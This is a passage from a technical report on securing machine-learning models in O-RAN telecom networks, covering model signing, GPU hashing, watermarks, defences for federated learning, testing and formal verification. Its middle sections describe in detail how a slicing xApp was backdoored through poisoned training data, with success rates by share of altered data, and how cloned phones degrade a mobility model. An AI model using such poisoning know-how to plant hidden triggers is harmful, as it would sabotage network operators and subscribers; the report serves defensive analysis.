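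The operator can connect the two versions by signing a statement that lists the hashes of the vendor's model, the operator's own data and the resulting model. An auditor can then trace the new model back to the vendor's signature. The auditor must still trust the operator's statement, because comparing the hashes of two files cannot show that one was derived from the other.

Some fine-tuning methods make it easier to establish where a model came from. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small set of additional weights called an adapter. The vendor's signature on the original stays valid, and the operator signs only the adapter. Somebody must also record which adapter belongs with which original, because the wrong pairing could produce bad forecasts even if both files are correctly signed. A signed manifest listing both files would be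 enough to record the pairing.

In other cases the operator retrains only the last few layers. Gan and Ghodsi's system can compute a separate hash for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that the remaining layers are still the vendor's. The added storage and signing time are small. For ResNet152, an image model that PyTorch stores as 932 separate layers, the record grew from 558 bytes to 294 kilobytes, and signing took 38 milliseconds instead of 9.

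A model may need signatures from many contributors. Spoczynski and Melara list data providers, developers of base models, fine-tuners, optimisers, deployment operators and regulators, and worry that checking dozens of signatures will become a bottleneck. In *Sentry*, a GPU verified the signatures of 128 data providers in 128 milliseconds, which suggests that it won't. Deciding what each signature attests to is harder. Spoczynski and Melara did not implement a scheme that combines several parties' signatures.

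In CSI compression, two companies may each own half of the model. A joint manifest could list the hashes of both halves, but the companies would have to agree on a new manifest whenever either released an update. In federated learning, the server can sign the combined model and list who contributed to each round, but it cannot verify the data they trained on.

### Hashing large models quickly

An operator that checks a model every time it loads must hash the whole file each time. Gan and Ghodsi found that this took up to 26 seconds on a CPU for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that occupies 8,623 MB. Most models in a telecom network are much smaller. A load forecaster with a million 32-bit weights occupies 4 MB and would take about 12 milliseconds to hash at the same rate. The delay is an obstacle for agents built on large language models, since a 100 GB model would take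 about five minutes.

*Sentry* moves the work to the GPU, where a large model has to go anyway. The usual way of hashing processes a file from beginning to end, which wastes a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. *Sentry* uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four blocks:

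root = h( h( h(B₁) ‖ h(B₂) ) ‖ h( h(B₃) ‖ h(B₄) ) )

The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. If only B₃ changes, the program recomputes h(B₃), then the hash of the right-hand pair, then the root, and reuses the other hashes. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks but about 20 levels of pairing, so when one block changes, updating the root takes about 20 hashes in addition to the block's own. This saving disappears if fine-tuning has changed every weight. The root also differs from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the signer and the checker must agree on the method in advance.

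Gan and Ghodsi compared their system, running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, with ordinary Sigstore hashing on a CPU. The fastest version, which hashes the weights in place in the card's memory, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest speedup was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, the speedup across all versions was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version needed 54 MB of additional memory, while a version that first copied all the weights into a single block needed 8,623 MB.

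GPT2-XL was the largest model in these tests, and it is small by current standards. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, designed a similar system for models above 100 GB. It passes the weights through the GPU in pieces if they do not fit. They chose the GPU partly for speed, but also because an attacker may be able to change the weights after a CPU checks them and before the GPU runs them. Checking the weights on the GPU is meant to close this gap, but the operator still has to establish that the model running hours or days later is the approved one.

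Spoczynski and Melara claim that their system reduces the time to process a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Seconds are plausible, since by their figures the link to the GPU carries 32 GB per second and transferring the weights alone takes about three seconds. The original time of minutes is less certain, because Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that a CPU could hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each in 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

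Their abridged Python example also falls short of the design. It reads the file once to compute the hash and again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Unless the caller supplies the signers' keys, the example reports success for every model, because it doesn't compare the hash with anything.

### Watermarks

A signature file is easy to delete, but the maker embeds a watermark in the model itself, so the evidence of origin stays with the weights. ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) covers the subject.

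Some watermarks are patterns in a model's weights, and the maker needs the model file to read them. Others are patterns in the model's behaviour. For example, the vendor of the xApp might choose 20 secret inputs, made up of measurements that no real cell would produce, and train the model to answer each with a particular odd forecast. To test a suspect copy, the vendor submits the inputs and counts the expected answers. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 10 chance of giving each expected answer, independently of the others, its chance of giving at least 15 of the 20 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

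Because 15 matches are enough, a watermark can survive changes that would make any hash check fail. Retraining shifts the weights, and some planted answers disappear sooner than others. Light fine-tuning often leaves enough of them to identify the model, but long retraining on new data or a deliberate attempt to remove the mark can leave too few. Survival depends heavily on the watermarking method and the model, so figures for an image classifier would be a poor guide to a load forecaster. The vendor could measure survival by retraining the marked model on several months of traffic, as the operator would, and counting the matches after each month.

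The same durability makes a watermark unreliable for detecting tampering. An intruder who fine-tunes the xApp's model to add a backdoor may leave most of the planted answers in place. The watermark would then correctly identify the vendor as the source of the original model without revealing the intruder's change. A watermark is therefore more useful to a vendor proving that someone has copied its model than to an operator deciding whether to run a model.

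A watermark based on secret inputs can interfere with an operator's scan for backdoors, because it works just like a backdoor and the scan may detect it. The vendor should disclose that the watermark exists, but if the vendor also reveals the secret inputs, anyone who learns them can train the watermark away. One compromise is to deposit the inputs with a third party, who can tell the operator whether a suspicious trigger is on the vendor's list.

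## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Premise 2 is that the data behind a model were sound, which no signature or provenance record can establish.

Some attackers who poison training data want the model to perform badly, which an operator can catch by testing it on clean data. Others want a backdoor, which the same tests will probably miss because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

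### How false data get in

Operators don't own the phones that supply much of their training data. 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) describes how an attacker could go through phones and base stations to reach the models that control the radio network. The models it considers put cells to sleep, balance load and manage handovers, so an attacker who corrupts their data might affect energy use, congestion or dropped calls.

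A phone can corrupt training data without breaking into anything, by sending false reports. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. An xApp trained on such reports will make worse decisions. Encryption does not prevent this, because the false report still arrives intact.

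O-RAN's open interfaces give attackers another way to tamper with training data. Base-station units send measurements to the near-real-time RIC over the E2 interface. If the operator runs E2 without authentication and encryption, an intruder on the link can insert false reports. Training data may also come from several vendors' equipment and applications. The O-RAN Alliance's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025) treats the trustworthiness of these data as a critical security question alongside privacy. Data can also be unsound without an attacker. If two vendors calculate cell load differently, a model trained on both will learn from inconsistent numbers.

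The *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), from the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), rates training data poisoning as a high risk for rApps and a medium risk for xApps. It also lists poisoning among the threats unique to Open RAN. Poisoning does not seem unique to Open RAN, since 3GPP's study covers radio networks in general, and models in the core also learn from phones' behaviour.

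### A backdoor in a slicing xApp

In 2023 Groen and colleagues described a hypothetical xApp that treats some phones unfairly whenever a trigger appears. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, built such an xApp in *How to Poison an xApp* (2025).

Their xApp divides a base station's capacity among three *slices*, which are shares of the network reserved for different kinds of traffic. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score (the reward) for each decision and learns to favour decisions that score well. Here the reward was the capacity the slices received relative to what they had requested. The hidden goal was to starve the mobile broadband slice by giving it only 3 of the 50 *resource blocks*, the units in which a base station hands out radio capacity, whenever the trigger appeared.

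The training data came from Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios exchange signals over simulated channels. The recordings cover 73 hours, seven base stations and 42 phones, and contain about 35.5 million observations after cleaning. Lacava and colleagues tried two published methods of planting the backdoor. TrojDRL alters rewards by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets makes its changes after a whole run of decisions has finished and adapts them to what happened in that run.

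They then measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen allocation. Each range below covers two different triggers:

| Share of training observations altered | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90–91% | 0.3–0.5% |
| 10% | 91–92% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1–2% | 0.3–0.4% |

The xApp chooses among 21 allocations, so a random pick would match the attacker's choice about 5% of the time. TrojDRL matched it less often than that at every setting. SleeperNets worked very well at 1% and 10% but failed at the lowest and highest settings.

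Surprisingly, altering more data made the attack fail. Lacava and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may have treated such frequent changes as noise and ignored the affected measurements. Or the changes may have overwhelmed the training, so that the model chose 3 blocks whether or not the trigger was present. In that case the low success rate is not reassuring, because the model is ruined, but an operator would notice this in ordinary tests and refuse to deploy the model.

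The live test used an xApp poisoned at the 10% level, running on a working near-real-time RIC in Colosseum, with one phone downloading data. Before the trigger, the xApp gave the broadband slice about 30 blocks on average. The trigger began about 21 seconds in, and the allocation fell to 3 blocks. The phone's throughput dropped by 87% on average, recovering occasionally when the trigger failed. This figure covers a single phone, although the abstract describes it as an average "network performance degradation". The test also compares the poisoned xApp only with itself before the trigger, so it does not show whether the backdoor had already made the xApp slightly worse than a clean one.

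In these experiments the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest vendor would. Lacava and colleagues excluded attackers who can alter only the measurements, on the grounds that O-RAN requires models to be trained offline before deployment. This reason is weak because, although offline training stops an attacker from interfering with a model while it learns on the live network, the training data is still recorded from that network and can include false reports from phones. The 1% result therefore shows what a vendor could do to its customers, but not that subscribers could do the same with false reports.

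Supplying the same share of records would also take many more phones in a commercial network. If all phones contribute equally, one phone out of 42 supplies more than 2% of the records, but in a network with a million phones, it would take 10,000 phones to supply 1%.

### Hostile phones and a mobility model

In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only phones. The attacker targets a model that predicts phones' movements, such as an operator might run in the NWDAF. 3GPP specifies the NWDAF's interfaces but not the model, so the researchers built their own.

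The data came from an Ericsson simulator using the real base-station layout of Airtel, an Indian operator, because no operator had published suitable data. The simulation covered 10,000 phones for each of three movement patterns, and a separate model for each pattern was trained on four days of data and tested on the fifth. A prediction counted as correct only if the model got both the base station and the length of stay right. The models were right 75.2% of the time for commuters, 44.8% for phones that moved like taxis and 37.6% for those that moved like street vendors.

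The hostile devices used cloned subscriber identities. Devices in different places took turns connecting under the same identity, so the network recorded them as one phone jumping between those places. With 100 of these devices, accuracy for the commuter group fell from 75% to 40%.

Al Atiiq and colleagues found that the 100 hostile devices did not noticeably change the accuracy of predictions for the 10,000 honest phones. The overall score fell because it also counted a great many unpredictable events from the hostile devices. If the model still gets 75% of honest events right and every hostile event wrong, the score falls to 40% when a little under half of all events are hostile. A few devices can produce that many events because they reconnect constantly. In the data used to test a defence, 200 hostile devices produced 142,560 records, while the 10,000 commuters produced 110,811.

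Poisoning could come later. An operator that saw the score collapse might conclude that people had started to move differently, and poison the model by retraining it on recent data that included the hostile records. Al Atiiq and colleagues argue that this would damage the model, but they did not retrain it to test this, and they classify their own work as an attack on a finished model.

The damage might be small for this model because it bases each prediction on one phone's history alone. A model that predicted a cell's load from all the phones in it would mix hostile and honest records directly. In either case, an operator should score the model separately on phones known to be honest before retraining it. In this simulation, that check would have shown that the model was fine.

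One of the attempts to mislead the model had little effect. It involved carrying a batch of phones along the same route, a trick that once created a fake traffic jam on Google Maps. For the taxi-like group, the attack slightly raised overall accuracy, probably because the attacker's phones were easier to predict than legitimate ones.

### Ten participants and one bad update

A server in federated learning has no training data to filter. It has only the participants' updates to the weights, which it usually averages:

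new weight = old weight + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose ten base stations train a shared load forecaster by averaging their updates. For one weight, nine stations send an update of 1 and a malicious station sends 100. The mean is (9 × 1 + 100) / 10 = 10.9, so the shared weight moves almost eleven times as far as the other nine updates alone would have moved it. All ten stations then receive the result. Averaging doesn't limit the damage, because the malicious station can send 1,000 instead of 100.

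Robust averaging rules are meant to limit the effect of a bad update. The simplest is the *median*, which is the middle value of the sorted updates, or the mean of the two middle values if the number of updates is even. Here the median is 1 however large the bad update is. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest updates and averages the rest, which also gives 1. *Clipping* keeps every update but shrinks any that exceed a maximum size. With a maximum of 2, the average is (9 × 1 + 2) / 10 = 1.1. The server applies the median or trimmed mean to each weight separately, whereas clipping normally limits the size of the whole update.

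The median fails if enough participants collude. If five of the ten send 100, the median is 50.5, and if six do, it is 100. The rule also works only if the ten participants are separate parties, so the operator has to control who may join.

A smaller group can still shift the median without sending anything unusual. Suppose seven honest base stations send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three colluders all send 1.3. The honest median is 1.0, but the median of all ten is 1.15. The mean of all ten is 1.09, so in this case the median does worse than the mean it replaced. Trimming three values from each end before averaging also gives 1.15. No filter for extreme values would catch the colluders, because an honest station also sent 1.3. A shift of 0.15 may not matter in one round, but colluders can push in the same direction every round.

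Robust aggregation rules can also fail when there is no attack. Suppose eight base stations serve housing estates and each send an update of 1, while two near a stadium each send 9 because their traffic is different. The mean is 2.6 and the median is 1. Using the median excludes the stadium's updates just as it would exclude an attacker's, so the shared model may go on underestimating the crowds.

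When a model has several weights, taking the median of each one can discard every participant's update. If three participants send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean moves every weight by a third, but the median of each weight is 0, so the model learns nothing from anyone. Telecom data are likely to cause this problem because a rural cell, a railway station and an office district have little in common. An operator could group similar cells and train one model for each group, but each group would then have fewer participants, so an attacker would need fewer colluders to control one.

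These defences can also conflict with privacy. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so some federated systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server can still compute a mean, but it cannot compute a median or see which participant sent 100. Participants can prove cryptographically that their updates are below a maximum size, which makes clipping easier to combine with secure aggregation. An operator that trains across its own base stations has less need to hide the updates from itself and can probably do without secure aggregation. The choice is harder when the updates come from phones or from several operators.

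### Filtering the data

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) separates defences that strengthen the model from defences that work with any model. Filtering the training data is in the second group, so an operator can do it without knowing the vendor's algorithm.

Al Atiiq and colleagues tried filtering the data with k-means, which sorts records into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They chose two groups, hoping that one would contain the honest records and the other the hostile ones. In the example they plot, k-means separates one honest phone from one hostile phone. The hostile phone stayed connected for the same time at every stop, while the honest phone's connection times varied.

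They describe the filter as effective but report no detection rate or false alarm rate. The test also favored the filter, because hostile records made up about 47% of the combined data, and in practice the share may be far smaller or zero. K-means always produces as many groups as the user asks for, so on a day without an attack it would split the honest phones into two groups, and the operator might discard the data from one of them.

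A simpler filter might have worked at least as well against this attack. A commuter's phone produced about 11 records, while a hostile device produced more than 700. Capping the number of training records from each subscriber would have removed most of the hostile data without classifying anyone. Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could vary the timing to avoid detection, but point out that longer stays produce fewer records and so weaken the attack. A cap would force the same trade-off, since a device could stay under it only by producing fewer records.

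Filters can also check for implausible values. Lacava and colleagues compared a trigger made of impossible measurements with one made of values within the normal range, and found no significant difference in success. A simple range check would reject only the impossible values. But neither of the in-range values ever occurs in the clean recordings, so a filter that compared new data with all previously seen values, not just the minimum and maximum, would have flagged both. It would also flag some rare but legitimate values, so someone would have to review the alerts. Lacava and colleagues recommend anomaly detection but did not test it on their own attack.

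They also discuss an earlier xApp that uses a neural network trained on past measurements to look for backdoor attacks. They call it promising, but its tests used only Internet of Things data, and it's unclear which attacks they covered. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI driven mobile network* explains that detection is difficult in general because models keep changing with training and new data. After a routine retraining, the operator has no fixed baseline of normal behaviour to compare against.

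### Tracing data to their source

If each record carries a protected label identifying the base station that supplied it, the operator can find everything that came from a compromised station. It then has to remove those records and retrain the model, because deleting them does not undo their effect on the model's weights.

Protecting the records on their way to the RIC adds little overhead, at least at the scale of a test. Groen and colleagues added IPsec, a standard way of encrypting and authenticating network traffic, to the E2 interface in Colosseum. It added at most 50 microseconds of processing delay, which is 0.5% of the 10 milliseconds available to the fastest xApps. The link could carry about 505 Mbps with the slowest encryption algorithm they tested and 1,370 Mbps with the fastest, while E2 traffic for ten phones averaged 3.5 Mbps. At the same rate, 1,000 phones would generate 350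 Mbps. The main overhead is processor time, which grows with the traffic.

This protection stops an intruder from changing reports on the link, but it doesn't stop a phone from sending false reports to a legitimate base station. Cloned identities make false reports even harder to trace, because the records point to a subscriber whose phone may not have sent them.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

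An operator that receives a finished model may never see the training data, so it might look for a backdoor in the model itself. The usual approach comes from research on image classifiers. For each possible output, a program searches for the smallest change that produces that output when applied to almost any input. If one output needs a much smaller change than the others, the program reports that change as a suspected trigger.

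A trigger search might report a control model's legitimate shortcuts as backdoors. For example, when no data are waiting for the broadband slice, the slicing xApp should give that slice very few blocks, whatever the other measurements are. The tester therefore needs to state which decisions would be wrong. This is fairly easy for the slicing xApp, because giving 3 blocks to a slice that urgently needs 30 is wrong when capacity is available.

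Small models are easier to search for hidden triggers because they run quickly. Trying every possible input is infeasible, but the triggers that Lacava and colleagues planted involved only two or three measurements. Their dataset has 20 measurements, which make 190 pairs. Testing each pair at 100 × 100 combinations of values, against 100 typical states of the network, takes 190 million runs. The model has only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so a graphics card could finish in minutes. Covering every set of three measurements would take 600 times as many runs, which is still possible for a model this small. This is an estimate, and no one has shown that the search works as a defence on an xApp. It would also miss a trigger that involved more measurements or a sequence over time. An operator could still try it before deployment with little effort.

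Retraining the model on the operator's own clean data is less dependable. A backdoor can survive light fine-tuning for the same reason a watermark can, and the operator would not know whether the backdoor was gone without already knowing the trigger.

### 3GPP's study of the radio network

3GPP could have required some of these defences. Its study made the robustness of radio-network models against poisoning one of two key issues, along with user privacy. The November 2022 draft says poisoning could cause outages, denial of service and poor performance. But 3GPP entered "N/A" under potential security requirements, and a note leaves countermeasures to the implementation. Ericsson had proposed almost the same wording to 3GPP the month before, but its version left countermeasures "potentially" to the implementation.

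The conclusions clause was still empty in that draft. The working group sent the study for approval with a cover note, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), which lists no outstanding or contentious issues. 3GPP issued the report as version 18.0.0 in June 2023. The clearest position on record is therefore the one in the draft, that poisoning is a real threat and that vendors should decide what to do about it.

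The draft's reason is that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, and several algorithms may serve the same purpose. The draft also assumes that an attacker may not know which algorithm the operator uses or be able to tell whether the attack has worked. That fits an attacker with a few phones, but a vendor that trains the model knows which algorithm it uses and whether the attack has worked.

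The variety of algorithms is a good reason not to prescribe one filter for everybody. But 3GPP could still have required vendors to take precautions that don't depend on the algorithm, such as recording the source of every training record or limiting how much any one subscriber contributes. Unless a later specification adds such requirements, an operator that wants them has to write them into its contracts.

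## Testing and proving behaviour before deployment

Premise 3 is that tests show the model meets its requirement. A promise that an xApp "balances load efficiently" is too vague to test, so the operator first has to write down which outputs would be wrong.

### Writing a requirement that a model can fail

A checkable property names a range of inputs and says what the output must be for all of them. For the traffic-steering xApp, one such property is that it never moves a phone to a cell whose load is above 85%. For every input x in the stated range and every cell c:

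load of c in x > 85% ⇒ g(x) ≠ c

Here g(x) is the cell to which the model moves the phone. A similar rule could require a slicing model to give the broadband slice at least 10 of the 50 resource blocks whenever that slice has data waiting and there is capacity to spare.

Such rules need exceptions. If a phone is losing its current cell and every neighbour is above 85%, the steering rule as written drops the call.

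Other useful properties compare the model's outputs for two inputs. If a cell's current load rises and nothing else changes, the forecast for that cell should not fall. A change of 1 dB in a signal reading should not change the chosen cell. The operator can require this only for phones that have one clearly better cell, because any model that chooses between cells must switch from one to the other at some point.

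Analysing the weights cannot prove that the load forecaster meets its illustrative contract (within 10 points, 95% of the time), because a forecast's accuracy depends on the load that follows, which is neither an input nor an output of the model. The operator can only estimate that accuracy from tests. The operator needs requirements that can be tested in this way as well as ones that can be proved, such as the steering rule, because an xApp that never moves any phone satisfies that rule but is useless.

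### Held-out data

The basic test uses data held out from training, and the tester should split the records by date. If the tester picks records at random, measurements taken seconds apart on the same evening end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by memorising that evening.

A model that passes every test may still break a rule it must never break. If n independent tests produce no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a violation, the rate could still be 0.1%, and at that rate an xApp that makes 36,000 decisions an hour would break the rule 36 times an hour. Lowering the limit to one violation an hour takes about 108,000 independent tests. In practice it takes more, because consecutive measurements of one cell are nearly identical and so hardly count as independent.

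Random tests are particularly bad at finding backdoors. Suppose one input in a million carries the trigger. The chance that a million random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Three million random tests would cut the chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger to 5%, but the attacker chooses how rare the trigger is. If each measurement has 100 equally likely values, a trigger that fixes three measurements is that rare, and one that fixes five appears in one random input in ten billion. A million tests would miss the rarer trigger 99.99% of the time. Recorded traffic may be worse than random inputs, since none of the triggers that Lacava and colleagues planted in their slicing xApp occurred in the clean recordings. A test that hits the trigger will barely change an average score, so the tester has to look at individual violations.

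Held-out data has another weakness when the model controls something, because the data records only what happened after the old controller's decisions. If the new xApp would have moved a phone that the old one left alone, the data doesn't show how the call would have gone. Off-policy evaluation estimates the answer by giving more weight to recorded cases in which the old controller chose the action the new one would choose. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned radio control, a project called 2OffRAN evaluated a handover model this way before deployment. The method has few relevant cases to use when the new model favours actions that the old one rarely took.

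### Simulators and digital twins

In a simulator, the model's decisions affect the simulated network. If the xApp moves fifty phones from cell A to cell B, B's load rises, and the xApp may then move them all back. Fixed records cannot reveal this kind of oscillation. Testers can also simulate a stadium crowd or a failed base station, run a second xApp to see whether the two make conflicting changes to the same cells, and check the 85% rule at every step.

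Simulator tests are only as reliable as the simulator, which may simplify radio channels, user movement, or the delay before a command takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* cites work in which models trained in a simulator did worse once users were distributed differently. A model trained and tested in the same simulator can pass by exploiting the simulator's errors. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the load, user positions and control delay from run to run, within ranges plausible for real networks.

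A *digital twin* is a simulator that engineers keep up to date with measurements from one real network. The survey describes a prototype, OpenTwin, that reproduced the network's performance measurements with up to 96% accuracy and let its developers test an energy-saving xApp without affecting live service. This result covers only one xApp on one experimental platform, and there is little evidence yet for twins that span several sites or vendors.

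Before handing over control, the operator can also run the new model in *shadow mode*, where the model receives live measurements and produces decisions, but only the old controller's decisions take effect. This exposes decisions that arrive late, break rules or use commands the base station doesn't support. It cannot show how the new model's decisions would have affected the network, so the operator still needs the simulator.

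### Searching for inputs that flip a decision

A tester can find failures much more effectively than by trying inputs at random. With access to the model's weights, a program can calculate which small change to each measurement pushes the output fastest towards a wrong decision, make that change, and repeat. Other methods need only the model's decisions.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) used one of these on traffic-steering code from the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project. One xApp in the code rates each phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor, and flags phones with bad service so that another xApp can determine whether to move them. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Experts labelled its training data by setting thresholds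 for each measurement.

The search began with one poor signal and one excellent signal from the training data. It repeatedly halved the distance between them to find where the classifier's output changes, then adjusted the measurements along that boundary and halved again. It ended with a signal that the classifier labels poor even though it is excellent by the experts' thresholds. A phone that could send such a signal would have good service but trigger alerts and needless handovers.

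This is fairly weak evidence that accurate models can be fragile. Habler and colleagues illustrate a single case and report neither the classifier's accuracy nor how often the attack succeeds. They worked offline on a fixed dataset, and some of the classifier's inputs describe the cell, which a phone doesn't control. A live attacker would also learn very little from each attempt, because a phone can detect only whether the network has moved it.

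The firmer numbers come from images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a network that classified 85.4% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. A verification program could prove that the correct answer survives every tiny change (at most 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value) for only 60.3% of the pictures, and it ran out of time on another 14.3%. The network classified the remaining 11% or so correctly, but a tiny change could make it get them wrong, even though its developers had trained it specifically to resist such changes. Nobody could tell from the accuracy score alone which of these groups a picture belonged to. The figures may not carry over to telecom models, because radio measurements differ from pictures and a load forecaster with ten inputs gives an attacker less room than an image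 with thousands.

If a search finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have violations that it missed. SoundnessBench, one set of problems in the competition, contains violations deliberately planted to be hard for the usual search methods to find. A backdoor trigger is similar, but an attacker plants it for malicious use.

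### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the neural network instead of single values.

Take a toy steering model with two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1: the strength s of a neighbouring cell's signal and that cell's load L. It has one hidden layer of two units:

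h₁ = max(0, s − L)

h₂ = max(0, s + L)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

The xApp moves the phone if the score is above zero. With a perfect signal and an empty cell, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the phone moves. The property to prove is that the phone never moves to a cell with a load of 0.8 or more, whatever the signal.

So s can be anything from 0 to 1, and L anything from 0.8 to 1. Then s − L lies between −1 and 0.2, h₁ between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ between 0.8 and 2. The score is at most 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is below zero, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

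Now try to prove the same thing for any load of 0.6 or more:

| Signal s | Load L | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 2 | −2 to −0.4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 2 | −2 to 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 2 | −2 to −0.3 |

In the second row the upper limit is 0.2, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The method combined the highest h₁, which needs a strong signal, with the lowest h₂, which needs no signal, and no real input can produce both. Splitting the signal range in half removes this contradiction, and the upper limit is then below zero in both halves.

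Real tools do the same, but they also track some of the links between units by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the inputs. They split wherever the bounds are still too loose. The number of splits can double with each unit, so large networks are hard to verify.

The annual competition gives the best picture of what is feasible. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. An operator shouldn't expect 94% on its own models, because the people who propose the problems choose the networks, ranges and time limits. The 138-million-weight network came with only 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. Difficulty can depend more on how many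 inputs may vary, and how widely, than on the number of weights. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder still. The proposers of a dedicated transformer set had cut the networks down to about 70,000 weights to make verification possible. Current tools are far from able to verify agents built on large language models.

Control models are much smaller, however. The poisoned slicing xApp has about 7,000 weights if it takes all 20 measurements as input. One long-standing benchmark in the competition has 45 networks, each with about 13,000 weights, that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Those networks are easier to verify because they have only five inputs, but the xApp is at least within the size range that the tools routinely handle.

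A proof that the xApp never starves the broadband slice while capacity is free could even rule out its backdoor. Any trigger within the range of inputs the proof covers would violate that property, however rare the trigger is. Some of the planted triggers used impossible measurements, so the range has to include those values unless the xApp rejects them. The proof would still miss a backdoor that caused a harm the property doesn't forbid.

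The tools have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from 8 of the 13 tools, including 1 from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. A claimed violation is easy to check, but there is no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, an operator could run two tools and compare their answers. The second-placed tool, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no recorded errors. But it uses some of the winner's methods, so the two could share a mistake.

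Another problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas processors round. A score of −0.00001 in exact arithmetic may come out positive on the RIC. It is therefore sensible to prove a margin, such as a score below −0.01, for the compressed file that will actually run.

### Verifying a controller over time

The methods above deal with one decision at a time, but a controller's decision changes its next inputs. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) point out in *On AI Verification in Open RAN* that verification becomes exponentially harder as the number of steps grows. Proving that an xApp never oscillates requires a mathematical model of the network as well as the xApp's weights. The competition includes a few problems of this kind, such as proving that a learned controller keeps a simplified drone stable. The proposers of that problem replaced the drone's physics with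 a small neural network that approximates it, even though the physics is well understood, and nobody has an equally good model of how the phones in a city behave.

Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, modelled an xApp that switches cells off, along with the network around it. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with known states and transitions, to look for the point at which saving more energy reduces service availability too much. They call their models simplified and recommend doing the analysis before developing the xApp. The analysis can expose a bad switching policy, but it doesn't examine trained weights, so its results wouldn't apply to a model that learned something other than the intended policy.

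*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* concludes that direct verification of neural xApps is less developed than verification of such simplified models. The competition's closest equivalent to a telecom controller is a group of neural networks that choose the bitrate for streamed video. Their proposers ask for bounded errors and for outputs that rise with the input, and they also had to adapt the networks to suit the tools. Verification of an xApp can therefore realistically target rules about single decisions today, but not guarantees about long-run behaviour.

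### Explanations and consistency checks

Some operators will be offered explanations of a model's decisions instead of proofs about its behaviour. One common method, SHAP, scores how much each measurement contributed to a decision, but it can take hours to explain a whole model. Another method trains a small decision tree to imitate the model and presents the tree's rules. Explanations are good for spotting absurdities, such as a steering model that relies on a phone's identity number, but they don't prove that the model obeys a rule. A tree that agrees with the model 99% of the time may differ from it on the inputs that carry a trigger, so a proof about the tree may not hold for the model.

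Soundrarajan and colleagues accept that explanation is not enough and propose a lightweight check that runs beside the model. Their example is a slicing xApp that, every 250 ms, sets the number of resource blocks for each of three slices (broadband, low-latency traffic and machine-type devices) and selects how to schedule the users in each. A decision tree predicts a user's slice from their bitrate, packet count and buffer size. The operator already knows the correct slice, so a wrong prediction indicates that the user's traffic no longer looks typical of that slice, perhaps because the xApp is allocating resources badly or because conditions have changed.

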